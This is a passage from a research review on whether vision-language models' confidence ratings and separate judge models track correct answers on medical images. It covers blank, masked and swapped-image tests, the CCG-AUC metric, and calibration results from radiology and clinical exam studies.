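High confidence can be justified without an image. If 90% of the X-rays in a set show a finding, 90% is the right confidence in "yes" before the rater sees the X-ray. But it is a problem if the score stays at 90% after the rater has seen an X-ray without the finding.

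A caption can also repeat the answering model's mistake. If a vision-language model misses a small pneumothorax (air around the lung) when it answers, the caption it writes will probably omit the pneumothorax too, so the judge will read a caption that agrees with the wrong answer.

### Blank and missing mammograms

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* has the most direct test of stated confidence without an image. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions about breast density and BI-RADS category. Each model chose an answer, scored every option from 0 to 100, and explained its reasoning in one sentence. The scores didn't have to add up to 100, so a model could give every option a low score.

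The models answered each question with the real mammogram, with an unrelated photograph, with a blank gray image and with no image. The options always included "None of the above", which counted as correct when there was no valid mammogram.

On 14,303 BI-RADS questions from the EMBED dataset, MedGemma's mean confidence in its chosen answer was 57 with the real images and 95 with blank or missing ones. InternVL3's rose from 18.5 to 57.6. The other two models, Lingshu and Qwen2-VL, gave near-zero scores to their own answers even with the real images, so their confidence could hardly fall further.

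The two increases have different explanations, because the models chose different answers. The table shows the percentage of BI-RADS questions on which each model chose "None of the above". The columns for invalid images average the photograph, blank image and no-image conditions.

| Model | EMBED, real image | EMBED, invalid image | RSNA, real image | RSNA, invalid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | about 0 | at most 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
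| Lingshu-7B | about 0 | at most 3.7 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.7 | 22.6 | 62.8 | 91.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.1 | 75.8 | 13.7 | 91.0 |

InternVL3 usually refused to choose a category without a mammogram, so part of its increase in confidence is probably justified, because refusing was correct. MedGemma almost always chose a category. Its confidence of 95 is too high even for an informed guess, because always guessing the most common category in EMBED would be right only 62.1% of the time. MedGemma was also overconfident with the real images, with a confidence of 57 and an accuracy of 37%.

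Qwen2-VL's 91.7% on the other dataset, RSNA, is weak evidence of good judgment, because the model also rejected all the categories for 63% of the real mammograms. Confidence in a refusal wasn't reliable either. InternVL3 gave "None of the above" a score of about 0 when it chose that answer for RSNA questions with no image.

Models sometimes report that an image is unusable and answer anyway. Felizzi and colleagues replaced the images in their 60 exam questions with a white placeholder and told the model it could decline to answer. The model pointed out the problem on 35 questions but still answered 29 of them confidently. All 60 questions were meant to require the image, but in earlier repeated runs the model had answered 38 of them correctly every time, both with and without the image.

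How firmly a model defends its answer doesn't show whether it used the image. The false claim that three specialists disagreed overturned 98.1% of answers with the placeholder and 94.4% with the real image. The bare request to reconsider overturned 51.8% with the placeholder and 62.5% with the real image.

Questions differ in how much they depend on the image. When *OpenMedReason* (2026) replaced the images in its benchmark with blank ones, accuracy fell by about 25% for each of five models, but a judge's scores for their reasoning fell by 30% to 51%. The models could still recall general medical facts but had trouble connecting them to the case.

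These tests are limited because a blank image is unlike anything a model would normally receive. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray with a photograph of a cat. Of the three multimodal models that used the X-rays, one refused to answer most questions, and every answer the three gave was no. This test shows a model's default answer but not whether its answer about a real X-ray depended on the relevant finding.

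### Confidence when the relevant region is hidden

Masking can test this more directly because it leaves most of the X-ray in place. Radiologists had marked the location of the finding for the 452 questions where one was present. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the marked region and divided each system's correct answers into those that changed and those that didn't. They compared the two groups' average confidence in the original answer. Confidence here is the probability the system assigned to its answer, not a number written in its response.

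| System | Confidence, answer changed | Confidence, answer unchanged | Answers changed / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 97.9% | 99.7% | 105 / 247 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 82.3% | 93.5% | 57 / 268 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 95.0% | 99.7% | 125 / 248 |
| RAD-DINO, image only | 68.7% | 91.2% | 27 / 403 |

Confidence was lower for answers that depended on the marked region. The paper reports no significance test, but a rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts each gap at more than three standard errors. This calculation doesn't account for patients who appear more than once.

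RAD-DINO has the largest gap even though it reads only the image, so the gap does not show that the more confident answers came from the text. A more likely explanation is that almost any disturbance can change an answer with a probability near 50%, while an answer at 99% needs a large one. The finding may also be visible outside the masked rectangle, and some X-rays had several marked regions but only one was masked. The result does show that high confidence doesn't indicate that an answer depended on the marked region.

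A black rectangle is itself an unusual feature. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* by using inpainting, which fills the region with plausible tissue. As a control, they made a matching edit elsewhere in the image. On a new external test set, three reference models still reported 31.5% to 42.3% of the erased lesions. The study's own model reported 8.3%, but it was also right about fewer of the images that did contain a lesion (47.6%, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon). The study didn't measure the models' confidence in their answers.

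### Refusing to answer from damaged images

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize when the evidence is inadequate. Four radiologists helped build and check a set of 300 cases, each with five answer options, one of which is a safe response, such as stating that the image doesn't show enough to answer. The models pick a letter and give no confidence score.

In one version of a case, a gray box covers the region needed for the answer, and the safe response is correct. In another, only that region is visible, and the original answer is correct. In the paper, accuracy was higher on the second version than on the first by 49.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 22.9 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.0 for GPT-5.5, but 27.1 points lower for GPT-5.4-nano.

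A large difference in accuracy between visible and covered regions implies many failures to refuse when the region is covered, although it can look like heavy use of the image. The difference for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 49.5 points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100% when the region is visible, the model was right in at most 50.5% of cases when it was covered. A radiologist who hadn't seen the cases before had a difference of only 4.5 points, because they usually gave the safe response when the region was covered.

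The paper's headline "silent failure" rates, 22.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.8% for the radiologist, come from questions with a false premise about an undamaged image. They therefore don't measure how either responds when visual evidence is missing.

Jiang and colleagues also blurred the images in steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% with clear images to 9.1% with no image. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the model was presumably choosing the safe response, which counts as wrong in this test. The radiologists had screened the questions to check that they depended on the image, which may be why the text helped so little.

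Hao and Floresca took questions that MedGemma answered correctly and with high confidence, then added noise or blur to each image at 13 increasing levels before replacing it with a black image. At the point where MedGemma's rate of confident, correct answers had fallen to what always giving the same answer would achieve, it still chose an answer over "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and type of damage. On VQA-RAD, it was more likely to answer when the question's wording revealed more about the correct answer.

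This matches *MedQ-Deg* (2026), which tested models on medical images with 18 kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so they became more overconfident as the images got worse. That study measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, and Hao and Floresca used token probabilities, so neither result shows what percentage a model would give if asked how confident it was.

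### CCG-AUC, a test of confidence with swapped images

Swapping in another patient's image avoids blank or damaged inputs. When Lotfinia and colleagues made swaps that reversed the correct answer, even the systems that used the image repeated 40% to 52% of the answers they had originally gotten right, all of which were now wrong. A useful confidence score would at least fall in these cases.

Xie and colleagues measure this with Counterfactual Confidence Grounding AUC (CCG-AUC). They replace each image with a real one that has the same question but a different reference answer. They then keep only the pairs in which the model answers correctly for the original image and incorrectly for the replacement. If $E$ is this set of pairs, and $c_i$ and $c_i'$ are the confidence with the original and replacement images, then

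$$\text{CCG-AUC} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{i \in E} \varphi(c_i - c_i')$$

where $\varphi$ is 1 if confidence fell, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it rose. A value of 1 means that confidence always falls, and 0.5 means that it falls no more often than it rises.

In an invented example, the question is always "Which organ is abnormal?"

| Pair | Answer with original image | Correct answer after swap | Answer after swap | Points |
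|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Liver, 90% (correct) | Lung | Liver, 60% | 1 |
| B | Lung, 95% (correct) | Heart | Lung, 95% | 0.5 |
| C | Heart, 80% (correct) | Lung | Heart, 85% | 0 |
| D | Lung, 90% (correct) | Kidney | Liver, 70% | 1 |
| E | Kidney, 85% (correct) | Liver | Liver, 80% | Excluded |

Pair E doesn't count because the model is still right after the swap. CCG-AUC for the other four is $(1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.625$. But in pair D, the rating may have fallen only because the model generally reports lower confidence when it answers "liver". To rule this out, a strict version keeps only pairs with the same answer before and after the swap. That leaves A, B and C and gives $1.5/3 = 0.5$. On yes/no questions the two versions give the same result, because a model that goes from right to wrong when the correct answer flips must have given the same answer both times.

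The table shows results on SLAKE for two small models that Xie and colleagues had first trained to answer more accurately. The last three rows come from follow-up queries that show each model the image again along with its own answer.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-VL-2B, AUROC | Qwen3-VL-2B, CCG-AUC | MedGemma-1.5-4B, AUROC | MedGemma-1.5-4B, CCG-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.503 |
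| Probability of "yes, correct" | 0.609 | 0.580 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Percentage, one wording | 0.517 | 0.532 | 0.597 | 0.557 |
| Percentage, four wordings averaged | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.626 | 0.548 |

The trained models' stated confidence did almost no better than chance on either measure. The main reason seems to be that many ratings were tied, since the models used only one or two values, all at the ends of the scale. Before training, CCG-AUC was somewhat higher, at 0.587 for Qwen and 0.535 for MedGemma.

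The follow-up queries, which had the models process the image again, helped only a little. They reached 0.52 to 0.63 on SLAKE and averaged 0.49 to 0.56 across six other datasets. The models' internal activations contained more information about the image. The DualRead method, which reads those activations, reached 0.78 and 0.82 on SLAKE.

A model with good discrimination can still have a poor CCG-AUC. When Xie and colleagues trained Qwen with a reward for calibrated confidence, its AUROC was 0.822 but its CCG-AUC was only 0.533. The model had probably learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which helps it rank answers to different questions but not answers to the same question about different patients.

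CCG-AUC measures only the direction of a change, so a fall from 95% to 94% counts as much as a fall from 95% to 20%. It also requires a dataset in which the same question recurs with different answers, and it excludes cases where the swap makes a wrong answer right.

Confidence can also change with the image in misleading ways. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) made tiny, deliberate changes to images that left the model's answers identical but gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones. The study used general images, not medical ones, and took most of its confidence scores from the model's internals.

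### What a judge can learn from a caption

A judge that reads only a caption, like AMANDA's, can respond to a swapped image only if the caption changes. If the question, answer and caption are the same for two patients, the judge receives identical input, and any difference between the two scores is random.

Suppose a model answers "no" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" for 100 X-rays, and eight of the patients do have one. The X-rays have identical captions that don't mention a pneumothorax. At best, the judge can give all 100 answers a confidence of 92%. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC is 0.5 because the eight dangerous mistakes get the same high score as the correct answers. Better reasoning by the judge wouldn't help, because nothing in its input shows which patients have a pneumothorax.

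The judge can still catch some errors by checking whether the text is consistent, but this check can also mislead it. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* includes a case where the correct category was BI-RADS 0, meaning more imaging is needed. InternVL3 answered 0 but described the breast as normal, which would be category 1. MedGemma also described it as normal and answered 1. A judge checking only the text would mark down the correct answer and accept the wrong one.

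Such cases could be common. On RSNA's BI-RADS questions, the answer and the explanation were both wrong in 56% of cases for MedGemma and 83% to 92% for the other models. The study counts these cases as agreement, although its definition would also include those where the answer and the explanation point to different wrong categories.

Follow-up questions add information only if the model answering them uses the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes whenever it gave an answer, whichever X-ray it received. AMANDA can use a model from the same family to answer its follow-up questions. If a judge asked LLaVA-Med-7B to confirm a finding, any answer would be yes, whether or not the X-ray showed the finding.

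Checking a caption against the image would catch some invented findings, but omissions need a separate check. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, compares phrases in a model's output with regions of the image and explicitly excludes omitted findings from its definition of an error. A caption written for the question would help more than a general one. For the mediastinum question, the prompt could require a statement about the position of the windpipe, so that a missing statement would at least be noticeable.

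A text-only judge can catch a missed finding if it has a reference answer, as the judge in *ClinFusion* (2026) does, but no reference answer exists for a new patient.

To test whether the rating depends on the image, one judge could score the same answers with the image, with only a caption, and with neither. No such comparison seems to have been published for medical images. *MedGEN-Bench* (2025) has a suitable prompt, which gives the judge the image, question and answer but no reference answer. The other version of the prompt adds a reference answer but keeps the image, so comparing the two wouldn't show what the image contributes. *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate these models, lists tests of visual grounding and reports of calibration among the largest gaps.

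The closest evidence comes from the follow-up queries in Xie and colleagues' study, where the rater saw the image but its confidence barely changed when the image was swapped. Those raters were small models rating their own answers, so a larger, separate judge might do better. CCG-AUC could test this if each swapped image came with a newly generated caption. A caption-only judge's score would then reflect what the captions captured, and any advantage for a judge that saw the image would show how much the captions left out.

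## How well do the ratings track correct answers in radiology and clinical tests?

When models rate their confidence in their own answers about radiology images, the ratings are nearly always too high and distinguish right answers from wrong ones moderately well at best. Calibration is much better on text-only exam questions, partly because the models get most of those right. Almost all of this evidence comes from self-ratings, so it shows little about how reliable separate judge models are.

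### Guesses about wrist fractures

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,298 wrist X-rays of 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. For each X-ray, the models were prompted to report whether there was a fracture, where it was, and their confidence from 0 to 100. Because the models are old, the results are mostly of historical interest, but they are a good example of how ratings can fail.

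| Model | Mean confidence when correct | Mean confidence when incorrect | AUROC, fracture or no fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 65.4 | 0.493 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.0 | 79.2 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.518 |

Gemini gave a 90 for 99.4% of the images.

The AUROC in the last column measures how well a fracture score separated X-rays with a fracture from those without. Haupt and colleagues calculated this score from each answer and its confidence, so "yes" with a confidence of 90 became 0.9 and "no" with a confidence of 90 became 0.1. An AUROC for confidence ratings usually measures whether correct answers got higher ratings than incorrect ones, but this one doesn't. The mean confidences are better evidence on that question, and for both Claude and Gemini they are practically identical for correct and incorrect answers.

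GPT-4o's higher confidence in its wrong answers can be explained by how it used the scale. It usually gave a high number with "yes" and a low number with "no", as if the prompt had asked for the chance of a fracture. Only 44% of the X-rays showed a fracture, so a model that is guessing will be wrong more often when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no". If it guessed "yes" 63% of the time with a confidence of 90, and "no" the rest of the time with a confidence of 10, its mean confidence would be about 56 for correct answers and 65 for incorrect ones. GPT-4o's actual means were almost exactly these.

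The models seem to have been guessing. Their accuracy per child was between 49.5% and 54.6%, while an ordinary image classifier trained on other X-rays from the same dataset reached 82%. If every answer to a yes/no question is a random guess, no rating can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The best a model can do is report 50% confidence, which Claude and Gemini did not do. The study therefore shows that a model can give high ratings while guessing, but it doesn't show how informative the ratings would be from a model that can detect fractures.

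### Ultrasound cases with five options

Han and colleagues' study was a more useful test because its models could interpret the images well enough. The 94 cases came from online quizzes of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine and had a median of four images each, sometimes including CT or MRI. The cases were fairly hard, as 59% of the society's subscribers, mainly radiologists and trainees, chose the right diagnosis on the median case.

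Each model answered every case 20 times and gave a percentage with each answer. The table compares four ways to get a confidence score from these runs.

| Model | Accuracy, first answer | AUROC, first self-rating | AUROC, mean self-rating | AUROC, share of top answer | AUROC, Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
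| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, but its first self-rating predicted whether its answer was correct barely better than chance. Its repeated answers agreed more often when they were right, so agreement between them gave information about its reliability that the percentage in a single reply didn't.

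The Top Weighted Score multiplies an option's share of the votes by its mean stated confidence. It had the highest AUROC for every model except Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose first self-rating did slightly better. Most of the benefit seems to come from collecting repeated answers, because multiplying by stated confidence added only 0.01 to 0.05 to the AUROC of the top answer's vote share alone.

Chance can strongly affect results from samples this small. For Gemini, the 95% confidence intervals for the first self-rating (0.439 to 0.625) and the Top Weighted Score (0.731 to 0.920) do not overlap, but for the other three models they overlap heavily. Han and colleagues also devised the Top Weighted Score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, so it may do worse on new ones. Averaging normally reduces noise, yet the first self-rating beat the average of many for both GPT-5 and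 Claude, which they suspect was also due to chance.

The Top Weighted Score also improved calibration for all four models. Compared with the first self-rating, the ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.098 for GPT-5, from 0.208 to 0.122 for Gemini, from 0.340 to 0.192 for Claude and from 0.468 to 0.356 for GPT-4o. Part of the improvement occurs because the score multiplies vote share by mean confidence, and the product of two numbers below 1 is smaller than either. For example, an answer with 95% of the votes and a mean confidence of 90% gets a score of 85.5%. Lowering every score improves an overconfident model's calibration even if the combination adds no new information, but it would worsen an underconfident model's calibration.

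Generating repeated answers is slow with models that reason at length. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds per case for one answer and nearly half an hour for 20. About ten answers were enough for stable estimates.

### Overconfidence on standard image questions

Byun and colleagues have the largest set of measurements for medical visual question answering. They asked eight open models 2,012 questions about 799 images, and 670 of the questions were yes/no. Their main figures measure confidence as the share of 20 repeated answers that agree, not as a number stated by the model.

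| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC, yes/no | AUROC, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (2) | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 | 0.586 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 | 0.551 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-VL (32) | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 | 0.521 | 0.641 |
| InternVL3 (2) | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 | 0.693 | 0.782 |
| InternVL3 (8) | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 | 0.663 | 0.764 |
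| InternVL3 (38) | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 | 0.662 | 0.740 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (7) | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 | 0.598 | 0.706 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34) | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 | 0.618 | 0.645 |

All eight models were overconfident, by 0.19 to 0.34, and larger models weren't consistently better calibrated. In the Qwen family, greater size made agreement between repeated answers less informative. The largest model was more accurate than the smallest, but it gave the same answer so consistently that there was little variation to separate right answers from wrong ones.

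Overconfidence was worse on open questions for every model, although the strict grading described earlier probably explains some of this.

When the models stated their confidence as a percentage along with the answer (verbalized confidence), the ECE was 0.15 to 0.38 on yes/no questions and 0.32 to 0.56 on open ones. AUROC was 0.52 to 0.63 on yes/no questions and 0.54 to 0.71 on open ones. Stated percentages ranked answers better than repeated sampling did for the two larger Qwen models, and worse for the other six.

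Larger models did seem slightly better calibrated when they stated their confidence as a percentage. On yes/no questions, the ECE fell with every increase in size in all three families, for example from 0.200 to 0.184 to 0.155 for Qwen. On open questions, it fell steadily only for Qwen. Even the lowest of these errors is large, so Byun and colleagues' conclusion that scaling doesn't fix overconfidence still holds, but the results from repeated answers support it more strongly than those from stated percentages.

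They also tried several ways of asking for the percentage, and none worked consistently:

- **A warning.** The prompt told the model that it would be punished for a wrong answer given with high confidence. For the three mid-sized models, the ECE on open questions got slightly worse.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** This raised the AUROC of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes/no questions from 0.600 to 0.733. For the larger LLaVA-NeXT model, AUROC hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.247 to 0.324.
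- **Three guesses with probabilities.** On open questions, this cut the ECE from 0.353 to 0.140 for the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 model and from 0.556 to 0.283 for the larger LLaVA-NeXT model. But a yes/no question has only two possible answers, so a third guess makes little sense. On those questions, the largest InternVL3 model had an AUROC of 0.294, which means that its wrong answers usually got higher probabilities than its right ones.
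- **A second query.** Asking for the percentage separately gave an ECE of 0.74 to 0.91 on open questions. This is probably an artifact. The first query didn't ask for only the answer, as the prompt for repeated sampling did, and the grader may have rejected the longer replies. It marked every open answer from the larger LLaVA-NeXT model as wrong, although the same model got 35% right with repeated sampling.

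Recalibration reduced the error far more than any of these prompts did. An earlier study, *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, also measured stated confidence on medical images, but only for closed questions and models with about seven billion parameters.

Commercial products are also overconfident. *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (Arun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.3 and two online tools called X-ray Interpreter on 257 X-rays, 176 of them with a bone tumor. The prompt ended with "How confident are you in your primary diagnosis? (0–100%)".

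| Product | Accuracy of main diagnosis | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray Interpreter, Gemini version | 56.1% | 88.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 52.6% | 85.4% |
| X-ray Interpreter, GPT-4.1 version | 36.2% | 91.1% |

The least accurate product was the most confident. Arun and colleagues describe ChatGPT as better calibrated, but its 33-point gap is still very large.

All three products gave higher average confidence ratings when they found no tumor (91.5% to 96.0%) than when they found one (83.5% to 87.5%). That could be dangerous, because ChatGPT missed 25% of the tumors and the GPT-4.1 tool missed 30%. However, the no-tumor averages combine missed tumors with X-rays that really were normal, so they don't show the ratings for missed tumors alone. The confidence question also fits normal X-rays badly, since they have no primary diagnosis to rate.

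The paper reports no AUROC. Its figures show that the GPT-4.1 tool never correctly diagnosed Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, so they don't support the paper's claim that the tool was more confident in wrong diagnoses than right ones for this cancer.

### Other medical images, and doctors' own ratings

Outside radiology, two studies from 2026 report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. *From ABCD to AI* tested models on images of possible melanomas, and *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested them on finding signs of a blocked artery in heart tracings.

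| Task | Model | Mean confidence when correct | Mean confidence when incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | GPT-5 | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| Melanoma | Grok 4 | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Melanoma | Gemini 3 | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| Heart tracings | ChatGPT | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Heart tracings | Gemini | 93.9% | 92.7% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave noticeably lower confidence ratings to their wrong answers about melanoma than to their correct ones. Gemini's ratings hardly differed between correct and wrong answers in either study. In the melanoma study, it was again the most accurate of the three models, at 71%, but its mean confidence was 84.6% when it missed a malignant lesion.

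On the heart tracings, the Brier score was 0.230 for ChatGPT and 0.400 for Gemini. Rating every answer 50%, which gives no information, would score 0.25, better than Gemini. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A rater that always gives 93% scores about 0.40 if 54% of its answers are right, so Gemini's result could come from giving the same high rating to answers that were often wrong.

*Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* reports some of the best calibration results on medical images. The models judged whether images from inside the bladder showed a malignant tumor. With the best of three prompts, the expected calibration error was 0.053 for GPT-5-Mini, 0.092 for GPT-5 and 0.194 for GPT-5.2, so the newest model was the worst calibrated. GPT-5-Mini was right 89.2% of the time, which left it less room for overconfidence.

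Doctors' own confidence ratings would be a useful standard of comparison. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models and a panel of dermatologists rated their confidence in possible diagnoses from 1 to 5. Across all the diagnoses they listed, the models' average ratings were 3.0 to 3.2 and the dermatologists' was 2.65. The lower average doesn't necessarily mean the dermatologists were better calibrated.

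The models' ratings barely varied, which is stronger evidence. Each model's average rating for its first choice was just over 4, the standard deviation was never more than half a point, and the ratings were nearly the same whether the dermatologists found the case easy or hard. The study measures calibration by agreement with dermatologists, so it could mark a model wrong for disagreeing with a mistaken panel. Han and colleagues recommend collecting human readers' confidence alongside the models' in radiology too.

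### Clinical questions in text

Text-only tests show how well self-ratings work when the model doesn't have to interpret an image. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and two rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. The models had to divide 100% among the four options.

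On average, confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. The abstract reports that GPT-4o had the largest gap, 5.4 points, but the results table lists a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-7B's confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

The means and standard deviations give a rough idea of discrimination. If the ratings of right and wrong answers both followed a bell curve, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, then

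$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For GPT-4o, this is $\Phi\big((64.4 - 59.0)/\sqrt{16.1^2 + 14.3^2}\big) = \Phi(0.25)$, or about 0.60. Real ratings cluster on a few values, so the figure is only approximate, but it puts one of the best models in this test at about the level of the weaker results on images.

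GPT-4o was underconfident, with an accuracy of 73.8% and a mean confidence of 63.0%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly underconfident. Weaker models tended to be more confident than stronger ones. Qwen2-7B, for example, had an accuracy of 46% but a mean confidence of 75.5%.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to get a score from 0 to 100. The wording was confusing because it told the model to "rate the uncertainty" of the answer but defined 100 as definitely certain.

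The ECE was 0.06 to 0.127, lower than in the results on images, but a model that is usually right can get a low ECE by always giving 100% confidence. These models were right 85% to 91% of the time, and at 90% accuracy, always giving 100% produces an ECE of 0.10. The last column of the table shows the ECE each model would have had if it had always given 100%.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
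|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |

Gemini 2.5's confidence ratings were almost no better than rating every answer 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings were closer to its real accuracy, with roughly half the error of a constant 100% rating. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it isn't clear how well any model's ratings separated its correct answers from its wrong ones.

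Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. The models were most accurate on skin and least accurate on preventive medicine, so the difference in calibration may mostly reflect how hard the questions were.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the text study closest to radiology. Three models answered 2,000 simulated patient questions about 200 written radiology reports, once with and once without details such as the patient's age and insurance, and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched the radiologists' consensus on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200.

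Each model gave most of its answers the same rating. GPT-4o mini rated 84.0% of its answers 9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 70.9% of its answers 9, and Grok 4 rated 69.2% of its answers 10. The correlation between rating and quality was at most 0.124. For GPT-4o mini, 16.1% of answers were inadequate, both overall and among those rated 8 or higher.

Shin and colleagues emphasize that 88.4% of the most serious errors, those with clinically significant misinformation, had ratings of 8 or higher. Nearly all answers were rated that high, however, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. Judging by the published rates, only about 3% of Claude's answers were rated below 8, but these included 10 of its 26 serious errors. A low rating from Claude was therefore a warning sign, though low ratings were rare and most of its serious errors did not receive one. Only 7 of GPT-4o mini's 113 serious errors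 were rated below 8.

### Why the results differ so much

Difficulty explains a lot. Three models appear in both Boie and colleagues' text test and Han and colleagues' ultrasound test:

| Model | Text, accuracy | Text, ECE | Ultrasound, accuracy | Ultrasound, ECE of first self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 67.0% | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 48.9% | 0.340 |
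| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 43.6% | 0.468 |

Assuming nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, GPT-4o's mean confidence fell from about 98% on the text questions to about 90% on the ultrasound cases, while its accuracy fell by 42 points. GPT-5's mean confidence fell from about 97% to 85%, around half as much as its accuracy, which fell by 24 points. Both models were less confident on the harder questions, but their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. A low ECE on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that the ratings will be calibrated on a hard one.

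The format of the question also affects discrimination. Suppose a model can answer 60 out of 100 questions, guesses the other 40, and always gives its guesses a lower rating. On open questions, where a guess is almost never right, its AUROC is 1. With five options, 8 guesses are right by luck, and the AUROC is 0.94. On yes/no questions, 20 guesses are right, and the AUROC falls to 0.875, although the ratings separate guesses from other answers equally well in all three formats. This may partly explain why all eight models that Byun and colleagues tested had a lower AUROC on yes/no questions than on open ones.

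The prompt may affect whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. GPT-4o was underconfident when it had to divide 100% among four options, but badly overconfident on ultrasound when it gave one percentage for its chosen answer. The two tests also differ in difficulty and in their use of images, so the prompt is only one possible cause. Another problem is that a model may give almost every answer a 9 or a 90. Those tied ratings can't separate correct answers from wrong ones, even if the few other ratings are informative.

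Newer models are much better at reading medical images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision scored 45% on that exam in an earlier test, and Gemini 2.5 Pro later scored 70%. The improvement is uneven. Gemini 3 Pro clearly benefited from access to the images, but access made no significant difference to GPT-5.1's accuracy.

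Models that read images better haven't reliably given better confidence ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave almost every wrist X-ray a rating of 90, and the first ratings from Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, were still nearly uninformative on ultrasound. Gemini's ratings can be informative in other settings, such as the general text questions in Dai and Wang's study. No confidence results on radiology cases seem to have been published for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether their ratings track correct answers on medical images any better.

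## Is a separate judge more reliable than the model that gave the answer?

A separate judge may be more reliable, but no published study seems to have compared one with the answering model on medical images by having both rate the same answers from the same information. In the closest experiment, a second model improved calibration a lot but discrimination only a little. Text-only tests show that models tend to favor their own answers, which is a good reason to use a separate judge. They also show that a judge can agree closely with clinicians and still miss harmful answers.

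### What a second model could add

A separate judge may catch mistakes that the answering model would repeat when checking its own answer. It may also have more medical knowledge, as when GPT-4o scores answers from a much smaller vision-language model in AMANDA. Because the judge did not produce the answer, its rating is not biased in favor of its own output.

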